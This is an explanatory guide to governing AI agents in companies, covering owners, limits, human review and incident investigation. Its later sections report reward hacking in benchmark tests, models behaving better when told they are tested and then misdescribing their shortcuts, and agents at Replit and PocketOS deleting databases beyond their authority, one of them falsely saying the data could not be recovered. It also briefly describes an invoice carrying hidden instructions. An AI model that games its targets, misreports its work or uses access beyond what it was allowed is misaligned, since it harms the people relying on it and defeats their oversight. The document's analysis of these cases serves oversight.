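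It also helps to redesign one division first and keep recording the same figures in another. If decisions speed up by 20% in both divisions, the new agents probably aren't the cause. Kharazian and colleagues compared early adopters with later ones for the same reason.

To find decisions without an owner, an auditor could draw 100 recent decisions at random and give the company two working days to produce, for each one, a person who can explain it and has the authority to change it. The company may find nobody, as it might for a loan made during a directly responsible individual's 90-day assignment that has since ended. Or it may produce a manager whose name is on the approval but who can say only that the agent recommended it. The auditor should count these two failures separately, because in the second kind the records look in order and the manager will take the blame if the decision turns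 out badly.

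## Giving every agent an owner and limits

A company can avoid both failures by deciding who answers for an agent before the agent makes its first decision. Suppose the kitchen appliance maker installs a purchasing agent that reorders motors, screws and packaging when they run low. Each order goes to one of 40 approved suppliers and can be for up to $20,000. Before switching the agent on, the company adds it to a list of agents, names an owner and writes down what the agent may do. The company also sets spending and access limits, decides when the agent must ask a person, arranges to log its actions and names the people who can stop it.

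Most of these steps appear in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in January 2026. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Companies in the framework's case studies mostly describe their own controls without measuring how many errors those controls prevent.

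### What restrains a buyer

A company controls a human buyer through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that these methods may not work on AI agents. A buyer who wants a bonus has a reason to find good prices, but an AI agent has no use for money. A developer might design an agent to care about its own funds, but the agent would then have a reason to put them ahead of the company's. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they can't do the task, which a bonus wouldn't change.

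Agents are harder to supervise than employees because they can act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can follow. Other AI agents could supervise them, but those can fail in the same ways. Supervision only finds problems, so a company also needs a way to deter them. A human buyer who takes bribes may lose a job, savings and the respect of colleagues, but an agent has none of these to lose. The company can switch the agent off, but Kolt warns that this may be expensive when a lot depends on the agent.

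Deven Desai, also a legal scholar, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that the way programs interact with each other makes it possible to prevent unwanted actions, perhaps more reliably than rules can with human agents. A human buyer who knows the spending limit can still sign a contract above it, but an AI purchasing agent can't place an order above $20,000 if the ordering system rejects all such orders from it.

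Who is right depends on how much of the job a company can turn into rules that software can check. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website with a $100,000 investment. No ordering system could reject every dishonest or reckless way of doing that. Desai and Riedl's answer works well for the purchasing agent because its job is much narrower.

Some bad orders will still get through. In an example from IMDA, an agent invents a stock figure, which leads to orders for too much or too little. If the purchasing agent misreads a stock of 4,000 motors as 400, it can buy $18,000 of unneeded motors from an approved supplier without exceeding its limit. So the company also needs a person with a reason to care whether the permitted orders make sense.

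### The register of owners

A company first needs to list its agents, including those that employees set up themselves and those that came with purchased software. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. The company can find many of them by checking its payments to AI vendors and the accounts with access to its systems. Each agent then needs its own identity, so that the ordering system can distinguish its orders from a buyer's.

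IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Only the first option gives the company a named owner who can explain an order and be disciplined.

The owner should also know the work. At PwC Singapore, part of the professional services network, agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the use is appropriate and has enough human oversight. A technical team builds and maintains the agents, a risk team advises on controls, and people must check a draft before using it. At the appliance maker, the procurement manager, Karin Holt, owns the purchasing agent, while the IT department keeps it running.

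| | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Procurement AI | Parts reordering agent, no. 14 |
| Owner | Procurement department | Karin Holt, procurement manager. Deputy: Peter Lang, senior buyer |
| Task | Makes purchasing more efficient | Reorders parts for current models when stock falls below a set level |
| Spending | In line with company policy | $20,000 per order, $30,000 per supplier per week, $250,000 per month |
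| Access | Purchasing systems | Reads stock and prices, and places orders with 40 approved suppliers. Cannot add suppliers or change bank details |
| Must ask | When unsure | When the price, quantity or timing is outside set ranges |
| Log | Yes | Every order and every rejected attempt, in a store that neither Holt nor the agent can edit |
| Who can stop it | IT | Holt, Lang or the warehouse shift manager |
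| Next review | None | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or the owner changes |

The bad entry is accurate but generic. If a supplier rings on Friday evening to ask why it has received six identical orders, whoever answers won't know whom to call. "When unsure" also leaves the agent to decide when it needs help, and the agent may be sure that there are only 400 motors when there are more.

### The test of a real owner

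For Holt to own the agent in practice and not just in the register, she must know what it does, have the power and time to change or stop it, and face consequences if she neglects it.

She doesn't need to know how the underlying model works. The operations director can test her knowledge by picking one of last month's orders at random, giving her the log and asking why the agent bought that quantity from that supplier. She should also be able to name the agent's usual mistakes, such as confusing two part numbers.

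An agent's owner has real power over it if she can lower its limits or switch it off without permission from IT, or from an executive who has promised savings from automation. A company can also ask when she last changed something. If she has changed nothing in a year, the agent may be excellent, or she may not know how to change it.

Time is the easiest of the four to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies span of control to AI agents and says it is crucial to establish how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Suppose Holt spends three hours a week on the purchasing agent, reading a sample of orders, answering its questions and checking prices. If she can spare 12 hours, she can own four such agents. At the same rate, a chief information officer listed in the register as the owner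 of 140 agents would need 420 hours a week.

The consequences matter because, as Kolt argues, penalties don't deter the agent. They have to reach someone they do deter. If Holt ignored warnings or never looked at the orders, the operations director can take away some of her authority. But Holt shouldn't be penalized for every bad order, because even a well-run agent will sometimes misread a stock figure.

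If Holt faced consequences without the other three conditions being met, she would be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability. If Holt had no time for the purchasing agent because the operations director had given her six other agents, the director should answer for that.

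### Spending and access limits

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, usually for a limited time. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Holt may sign orders up to $50,000, so she can let the agent spend $20,000 at a time but not $60,000.

That rule is too weak for software that works quickly. Holt would notice if she had signed 300 orders in a month, but the agent could place 300 orders of $20,000 and commit the company to $6 million. The monthly limit of $250,000 prevents this. The weekly limit for each supplier keeps the agent from splitting a large purchase, such as by placing three orders of $18,000 when it needs $54,000 worth of motors. The agent might do this without trying to evade the rules, simply because small orders go through.

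The ordering system has to enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore or misread a limit that appears only in its instructions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar case in October 2026 when he proposed that companies treat AI models as insider risks, like employees with access to important systems who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to assume that any advanced model could be compromised, and to keep the controls on its access and actions outside the model. He calls this separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He also says that a vendor's assurances don't relieve the company of responsibility.

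Companies already treat people this way. Neely (2026) observes in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because being able to do something doesn't give someone the authority to do it. For the same reason, the purchasing agent can't add suppliers or change their bank details. A fraudster might send an invoice with hidden instructions to replace a supplier's account number. Even if the agent follows them, the change fails because the agent's login doesn't allow it.

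The data privacy company Terminal 3 goes further with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything else, and the agent never sees salaries or account numbers. Because the authorisation covers only one run, the director has to think about the limits every month. The appliance maker could do the same with its monthly $250,000.

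The comparison with employees is imperfect because 30 agents built on one model might all start making the same mistake at once after an update, which 30 human buyers are unlikely to do. Nadella partly addresses this by proposing that no important outcome should depend on a single model and that no model should check its own work. He has a commercial interest, since Microsoft offers a system for managing agents' identities, but most of his advice is ordinary security practice that companies adopted long before AI agents.

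### When the agent must ask

IMDA suggests requiring human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. Holt could require the purchasing agent to get approval when a price is more than 10% above the last one or a quantity is more than twice the usual. Neither rule would catch the misread stock figure if the agent ordered a normal quantity of motors two months early, so she also needs a rule for orders that come much sooner than expected.

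Dayos, a company that sells AI agents for office work, sorted its own IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

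If nobody answers the agent's question, the order should wait. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the agent can't reach a supervisor, or when the agent tries something that no approval rule covers. The company has to keep the questions few enough for Holt to read them properly, or she will start approving orders out of habit.

### Logging and stopping

For each order, the log should record the stock figure and price the agent read, the limits that applied, the model version and instructions, and the name of anyone who approved it. It should also record rejected attempts, because a sudden rise in them may be the first sign that something is wrong. Holt shouldn't be able to delete entries, since they are also evidence of how well she has done her job.

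The agent's explanation is less reliable than these records. Nadella insists that a model's reasoning be open to inspection, but says nobody yet knows how to make its outputs reliably faithful. IMDA likewise warns that a model's written reasoning may not be a true account of why it acted. If the agent writes that it chose a supplier for quick delivery, Holt can treat that as a clue and check which delivery times it had looked up.

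Nadella also wants an "emergency brake", so that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. The purchasing agent works at night, when Holt is off, so her deputy and the warehouse shift manager can also stop it, but only Holt can restart it. Stopping it blocks new orders and holds any that haven't gone out, but somebody still has to ring the suppliers about orders they have already accepted.

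Holt will hesitate to stop the agent if the buyers no longer remember how to reorder motors. IMDA warns that employees can lose the ability to do critical work by hand, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks to maintain their skills. The appliance maker could switch the agent off for one day every quarter and let the buyers place the orders, which would also show whether the switch works.

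### When the owner leaves

Suppose Holt resigns. If the agent had been using her login, it would stop working when IT closed her account, or keep ordering in her name if IT forgot to close it. Because it has its own identity, it keeps working, but nobody is responsible for it.

The company can prevent this by linking the register to its staff records, so that a resignation, transfer or long absence triggers a change of owner. Peter Lang, the deputy, takes over at once. He may sign orders only up to $10,000, so the agent's limit falls to that amount until a permanent owner accepts the job. Before Holt leaves, she goes through the agent's recent mistakes with her successor, who has to explain a few orders from the log. If nobody has accepted the job after 30 days, the company switches the agent off. Without a deadline, an agent that causes no trouble could stay with a temporary owner for years.

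The register should also record when each person owned the agent. The new owner has to sort out late deliveries from Holt's time, but shouldn't take the blame for the limits she set. Frequent changes of owner make this harder, so 90-day assignments like those at Block would be too short.

### When the agent hands on a task

The purchasing agent may also use other agents, for example by asking one in the logistics department to book a lorry for the motors. Kolt explains that under the common law, a legal agent can usually appoint another only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach the principal. The purchasing agent isn't a legal agent, but the company can adopt much the same rule by listing the agents the purchasing agent may use and requiring it to ask before using any other.

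IMDA says an agent's authority should generally be non-transferable, but Tomašev and colleagues let an agent pass on part of its authority. The appliance maker can satisfy both by issuing the logistics agent a new, narrower permission to book one lorry for one order, for up to $600. The permission expires on delivery and doesn't let the agent order motors or see what they cost. If someone stops the purchasing agent, the system also cancels this permission.

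Responsibility doesn't shrink in the same way. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, whoever accepts a task remains accountable for all of it, even when a subcontractor is at fault. If A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, then A holds B liable for C's mistakes, and B tries to recover the loss from C. At the appliance maker, the agents' owners take these positions. If the lorry takes the motors to the wrong factory, the purchasing agent's owner has to explain the delay to the operations director, and can demand an explanation from the logistics agent's owner.

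Longer chains of agents are riskier because a small misunderstanding can pass from one agent to the next. If each of four agents interprets its instructions correctly 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four will be right only about 92% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to question ambiguous requests. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get fresh authority from a person.

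An AI agent has no legal personality, so the first option works only if a company takes responsibility for the agent, such as a haulier whose contract makes it pay for mistakes by its own agents and subcontractors. Any company can use the second option. The design in Tomašev and colleagues' paper is untested, and parts of it depend on agents bidding for work in online markets, but a firebreak can be as simple as a rule that the logistics agent must ask its owner before passing the booking to anyone else.

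## Setting up human review

Human review means that a person checks an agent's decision before or after it takes effect. Karin Holt can review the purchasing agent's questions properly because there are few of them. But suppose the appliance maker has a second agent that decides whether customers with a broken mixer get a new one under warranty, and it handles 2,000 claims a week. Maria Costa, the customer service manager who owns this agent, has to choose which of its decisions people will check, and whether they check them before or after the customer gets an answer.

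### Forms of review

Costa would have the most control if a reviewer had to approve every decision before it reached the customer. Prior approval suits decisions that are rare and hard to undo, such as signing the annual motor contract. For warranty claims, it would make customers wait and limit the agent to its reviewers' pace.

She could instead let the agent act while someone monitors it and can take over. Monitoring works when a task lasts several minutes, such as a conversation with a customer, because the person watching may notice a problem developing. It is little use when the agent decides a claim in two seconds.

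Reviewers can also check a sample of decisions afterwards. This delays nobody, but they find errors only after those errors have taken effect. Costa can still send a mixer to a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused, but she probably can't get one back from a customer whose claim it approved after the warranty had expired. If the sample is random, she can also use it to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

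Finally, people can review only the cases that software flags, for example because a claim is expensive or a photo is blurred. This takes the least time, but reviewers never see mistakes that look ordinary. An agent may assign the same confidence to a misread year on a receipt as to a correct one.

A company can combine these, as Dayos does with its IT requests.

### What it takes to check 2,000 decisions

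Suppose the warranty agent makes 2,000 decisions a week and gets 1% of them, or 20, wrong. A proper check takes three minutes, because the reviewer has to open the receipt, look at the photos and read what the customer wrote. Checking every decision this way would take 100 hours a week. If Costa has one reviewer working 40 hours a week, that person has 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks.

Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch 60% of those they look at, a full review stops 12 errors a week and lets 8 through.

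| What people review | Hours a week | Errors among the reviewed decisions | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at 3 minutes each | 100 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Everything, at 72 seconds each | 40 | 20 | Probably fewer than 12 | Probably more than 8 |
| A random tenth, at 3 minutes each | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| The riskiest tenth, at 3 minutes each | 10 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The last row assumes that half of all errors fall in the riskiest tenth of claims. If so, reviewing that tenth catches five times as many errors as reviewing a random tenth, in the same ten hours. But if the company has misjudged what makes a claim risky, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

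Costa would also learn nothing about the other 1,800 decisions. If an update made the agent refuse every claim with a handwritten receipt, and nobody had thought to flag those claims, the riskiest tenth would look the same as before. She could also review 100 random claims from the rest, bringing the total review time to 15 hours.

Random samples need time to be informative. A random tenth of the claims will contain none of the 20 errors in about one week out of eight, so a single week with no errors in the sample is very weak evidence that the agent is accurate. Reviewers also miss 40% of the errors they see, so they will report an error rate of about 0.6% when the true rate is 1%. Costa can measure the share they miss by adding claims she knows the agent got wrong and counting how many the reviewers notice.

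A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other too, and each may count on the other to be careful. If two people each missed 40% of errors independently, they would both miss only 16%, or about three of the 20.

### The Alibaba experiment

In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested monitoring with real customers on its shopping site Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 kept handling all their chats themselves. Nobody in the study used the agent in the first two weeks of the month, so the researchers could compare how each group's results changed after supervision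 began on 15 August.

The agent took only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Supervisors could watch its chats on a screen and take over at any time. Software also monitored the chats and called in the supervisor when the agent couldn't solve a problem or the customer seemed frustrated. The supervisors continued to handle all other requests. Workers in the study had about three chats open at once.

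The supervisors were freelancers, and Alibaba paid them per chat. For non-standard requests, it multiplied this pay by a quality bonus. For standard requests, it paid by volume whether the worker or the agent did the work, and the researchers mention no quality bonus. Supervisors therefore seem to have earned the same whether they stepped in to fix a chat or let the agent finish it badly.

Across all chats, the average length fell by about 3%, with no detectable change in customer ratings or in the share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week. But ratings moved in opposite directions for different kinds of chats. Chats about standard requests became about 15% shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. In the chats that supervisors still handled from start to finish, ratings rose by 0.09 points and the length fell by about 2%. Supervisors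 switched away from these chats less often, presumably because the agent freed up some of their attention.

Wang and colleagues then compared the 11,069 chats that the agent handled with similar chats in the other group.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
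| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in without a flag | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The changes in chat length given here differ from the paper's because the researchers read estimated changes in the logarithm of length directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. They report that chats became 64.6% shorter when nobody stepped in, but their estimate corresponds to about 48%.

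People did well when they took over chats the agent lacked the ability to handle, though they took longer than if they had handled the chat from the start. They did much worse when software called them in because a customer was frustrated. Supervisors who stepped in on their own usually did so earlier and lost less of the customer's goodwill, so the researchers conclude that timing matters.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba chose the supervisors at random, but which customers got angry and when a supervisor stepped in were not random. The similar chats in the other group include many in which the customer never got angry, so part of the difference comes from comparing chats that went badly with chats that went normally.

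Supervisors also put less effort into the chats with frustrated customers. After taking over, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10 when the agent couldn't solve a problem, and they did less to find out what was wrong or offer solutions. The researchers suggest that the supervisors had given up on chats they thought they couldn't save. Alibaba paid the same for both kinds of chat, so pay doesn't explain the difference, but a bonus for saving the chats with frustrated customers might have reduced it.

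A company that reviews only flagged cases can miss dissatisfied customers. In the Alibaba chats where the software raised no flag and the supervisor did not step in, customers gave ratings almost as low, relative to similar chats, as in those where they had become visibly frustrated. They came back no more often, so the agent had probably solved their problems, and the researchers attribute the low ratings to the way it communicated. Alibaba could see this dissatisfaction only in the ratings, and customers rated 17% of all chats.

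A company could give supervision to a specialised team. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a team in their experiment, but they expect it would step in sooner. They also expect it would lose touch with ordinary requests and suffer from dealing with angry customers all day.

### Automation bias

At 72 seconds per claim, Costa's reviewer sees about one wrong decision every two hours, with about a hundred correct ones in between. Many people in this position start to approve decisions without really checking them. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations despite evidence against them, or to stop looking for such evidence.

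The bias is hard to see in a company's records because careless and careful reviewers have similar approval rates. A reviewer who approves all 2,000 decisions without opening a receipt will be right 99% of the time, and one who reads every file carefully will disagree with the agent only slightly more often. Their responses to the claims that Costa planted would show which reviewer was careful.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software that governments use. Green finds that these policies assume people can do the job, while research suggests that they mostly can't. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones.

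He also argues that such rules can do harm. An agency that would hesitate to use an unreliable algorithm on its own may adopt it once a person has to confirm the result. The rule makes the system look legitimate without improving it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to the employee who confirmed the result, which puts that employee in a moral crumple zone.

Green wrote about governments, but he and a co-author extended the warning to companies in an article for Slate. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), they argued that even "meaningful" human involvement should not be presented as an antidote to A.I. harm. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports a more mundane problem Green has raised, that overseers have many cases and little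 time. Even so, Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the process is becoming the default safeguard in American government.

Human review can still help, despite Green's evidence. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors still spare 12 customers a week from an error, and Alibaba's supervisors rescued chats that the agent couldn't finish. Green's argument is strongest against a company that counts on its reviewers to catch everything and so accepts an agent it would otherwise have rejected.

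He proposes that agencies should have to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and that the public should be able to examine their reasons. A company can test its own oversight with little work. Costa could give her reviewers 500 old claims, including 50 that she knows the agent decided wrongly, and allow 72 seconds per claim, or ten hours in total. If they find only 15 of the 50, she needs more reviewers, fewer claims to review or a better agent.

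### When the agent's answer becomes the default

Even reviewers who notice an error may not say so. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about the AI systems they used in healthcare, finance and management. In all five management cases, the system's output had become the default instruction. A recruiting director said his team usually went with the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. He said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

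His colleagues didn't have to explain why they agreed. If Costa's reviewer can agree with one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree, the reviewer will side with the agent in most doubtful cases.

The six doctors in the study were in a better position, because checking and overruling the software was a normal part of their work. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan was unlike the ones it was trained on, so he would know when to be suspicious. The warranty agent could similarly flag receipts whose format it had rarely seen.

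The five bank employees had the least power. Software approved or refused loans, and they had to explain the result to the customer, often without knowing the reason. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had missed something important, but they had few ways to record this or change the decision. Lee and colleagues call the general problem of workers having to answer for outcomes that the AI decides "accountability-authority asymmetry". A company can't count such employees as reviewers, however many decisions they handle.

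Some problems are visible only across many decisions. A crew member at a multinational chain wondered why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. Each schedule might have been reasonable on its own, so someone checking them one by one could have approved them all. Reviewers of the warranty agent should also look for patterns across claims, such as the share it refuses in each region or for each mixer model.

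Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the study also counted simpler software that follows fixed rules as AI. But the remedies are easy enough to try anyway. Costa could ask reviewers for a one-line reason when they agree with the agent as well as when they disagree. For every twentieth claim, she could hide the agent's answer until the reviewer has decided, which would also show how often the reviewer and the agent differ when they judge separately.

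### The case for removing the reviewer

If reviewers are slow, biased and reluctant to object, a company might do better without them. Cheek (2026) argues in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on human involvement in decisions "a machine could have made yesterday". Cheek, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, is referring to decisions about prices, delivery routes and customer questions. He says a person's hesitation in these decisions slows the work without making it safer.

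His main example is automatic emergency braking, which stops a car before the driver has noticed the danger. It's a good example of a machine that should not need human approval to act. The fatal Uber crash in Arizona also supports his point, since Uber had set up its car to leave emergency braking to the backup driver.

Unlike braking, few office decisions have to happen within a second, so an hour-long check may do little harm. Wrong decisions can also be harder to notice. Everyone can see whether a car has stopped in time, but a customer whose claim was wrongly refused may just buy another brand. Alibaba's results partly support Cheek. When nobody stepped in, chats took about half as long and customers came back no more often, but they liked the service less.

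Cheek accepts that review is necessary at first. A company initially spends more time auditing an agent than it would have spent doing the work, which he calls a "reliability tax". Companies that persist eventually reach what he calls "trust-based autonomy". He would still reserve people for cases that need distinctly human abilities and where delegating to AI could do harm, even with guardrails.

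The excerpt doesn't explain how a company can tell that it has reached this stage. One way is to keep checking randomly chosen decisions until the evidence is good enough. If reviewers check 300 and find no errors, Costa can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, as long as the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 60% of errors, she needs about 500 checks. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, she needs ten times as many. She would also have to repeat at least some of the checks after each update to the underlying model.

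Cheek is probably right about a large share of routine decisions. A company that approves every warranty claim for a $40 mixer by hand may spend more on reviewers than it would lose through errors. But a company can stop approving decisions in advance and still review some afterward, and Costa would need to check a small random sample to find out if the agent got worse.

### What the EU AI Act requires

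Companies in the European Union won't be free to remove people from some decisions. The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, including those used to recruit, promote or dismiss people, monitor their performance, or assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The warranty and purchasing agents probably aren't high-risk, but an agent that ranks employees for promotion is, and one that takes over a middle manager's job of assigning work may be too.

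Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
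- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the company that uses the system in its own work. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. If the system presents a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

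These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and promotion, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery or medical devices.

Green's objection applies to parts of Article 14. A reviewer who remains aware of automation bias still has only 72 seconds, and the Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee. It requires a second person to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Article 26 is more useful because it requires reviewers to have "authority" and "support", which many lack. An employer arguably breaks this rule if its reviewers have no time to read the files, or if the system gives them no way to change a result. Courts haven't yet decided how much time and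 power is enough.

### Looking for shortcuts

Reviewers usually look for mistakes, such as a misread receipt. But an agent can also meet its target in a way nobody wanted. Suppose Costa judges the warranty agent by how many claims it closes within a day. The agent could ask a customer for one more photo late in the evening, then mark the claim as withdrawn if the customer hasn't replied by morning. A reviewer who checks only refusals wouldn't see these claims, because they are marked as withdrawn.

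AI researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

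These scenarios are tests, so the rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat on warranty claims. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% too, but its true rate on the test could be from 1.2% to 7.8%. The best and worst models still differ enough to matter when a company chooses one.

Some models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post its author calls very tentative, describes adding a line to one test telling the model it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. The line hardly changed the previous version's behaviour. This gives companies a reason to sample an agent's real work rather than rely only on tests before launch.

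Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't enough. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which all five models took forbidden shortcuts. When testers asked afterwards, the models described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time. The institute used software to read each model's full record of reasoning and actions, and warns that the software may have missed some cases.

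The records are still worth reading. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that in 72% of cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit also cut cheating by almost 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks. Costa could similarly change the claims system so that only a customer can withdraw a claim. That would prevent this shortcut altogether and free her reviewers to look for others.

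Once reviewers find a shortcut, they also have to keep other agents from learning it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. So if several warranty agents share a record of past claims, a reviewer who rejects a shortcut should save a copy where the agents can't read it, then delete the original from the shared record.

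## Tracing a failed decision back to people

Even good reviewers miss some of an agent's mistakes, and eventually one causes serious harm. The company then has to find out which people made it possible. One cause, such as the agent or the employee who approved its last step, is usually obvious within an hour, and it is tempting to stop looking there.

### How to investigate

Investigators should save the evidence before anyone repairs anything. They stop the agent, then copy its log, its instructions, the model version and the settings that determined when it had to ask a person. If the agent used an access token (a string of characters that lets software into a system), they record what the token allowed before cancelling it. The vendor and the cloud provider hold some of the evidence and may delete their logs after a few weeks, so the company should ask for copies the same day.

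Next, they put the events in order, working from timestamps, not memory. They also need to check anything the agent says about itself. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though its user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes, as Fortune (2025) reported. Vanlightly adds that the agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

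Once they have the sequence, investigators list every human choice that made the harm possible or made it worse, including choices not to change something. For each, they ask who knew about the danger, who could have prevented the harm and who had a duty to. That duty may come from a job description, a contract or a promise to customers.

The person who knew about a problem is often not the person who could have fixed it or was supposed to. An engineer may know that an access token grants too many permissions but have no authority to replace it, while the manager who could replace it has never heard of it. Blaming either of them achieves little if nobody had the job of passing on the warning. The case for holding someone accountable is strongest when the same person or team knew about the problem, could have acted and was supposed to.

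### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live database that held its customers' data. PocketOS kept the database with the cloud provider Railway.

The next day, the company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for tests. It ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to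 delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to step in, so the human choices that mattered came earlier.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a confession. A reader could use the log to check parts of the answer, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but not what the agent "guessed".

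The rule the agent quoted in its confession forbids destructive commands to git, the software that tracks versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't cover it, a detail Crane passes over. Whoever wrote the rule was apparently thinking about lost code, not lost customer data.

### What each company could have done

| Who | The choice | What would have prevented or reduced the harm |
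|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept the token in a file the agent could read | Storing it out of the agent's reach |
| PocketOS | Had no usable backup of its own from the last three months | A daily copy with another company |
| Cursor | Built an agent that could send the command without a person's approval | A check outside the model that blocks deletions |
| Anthropic | Released a model that could delete data without a request to do so | Training the model to stop and ask |
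| Railway | Made deletions immediate when they came from a program | The 48-hour delay it already used on its website |
| Railway | Let a customer create an all-powerful token without a clear warning | Narrow permissions by default |

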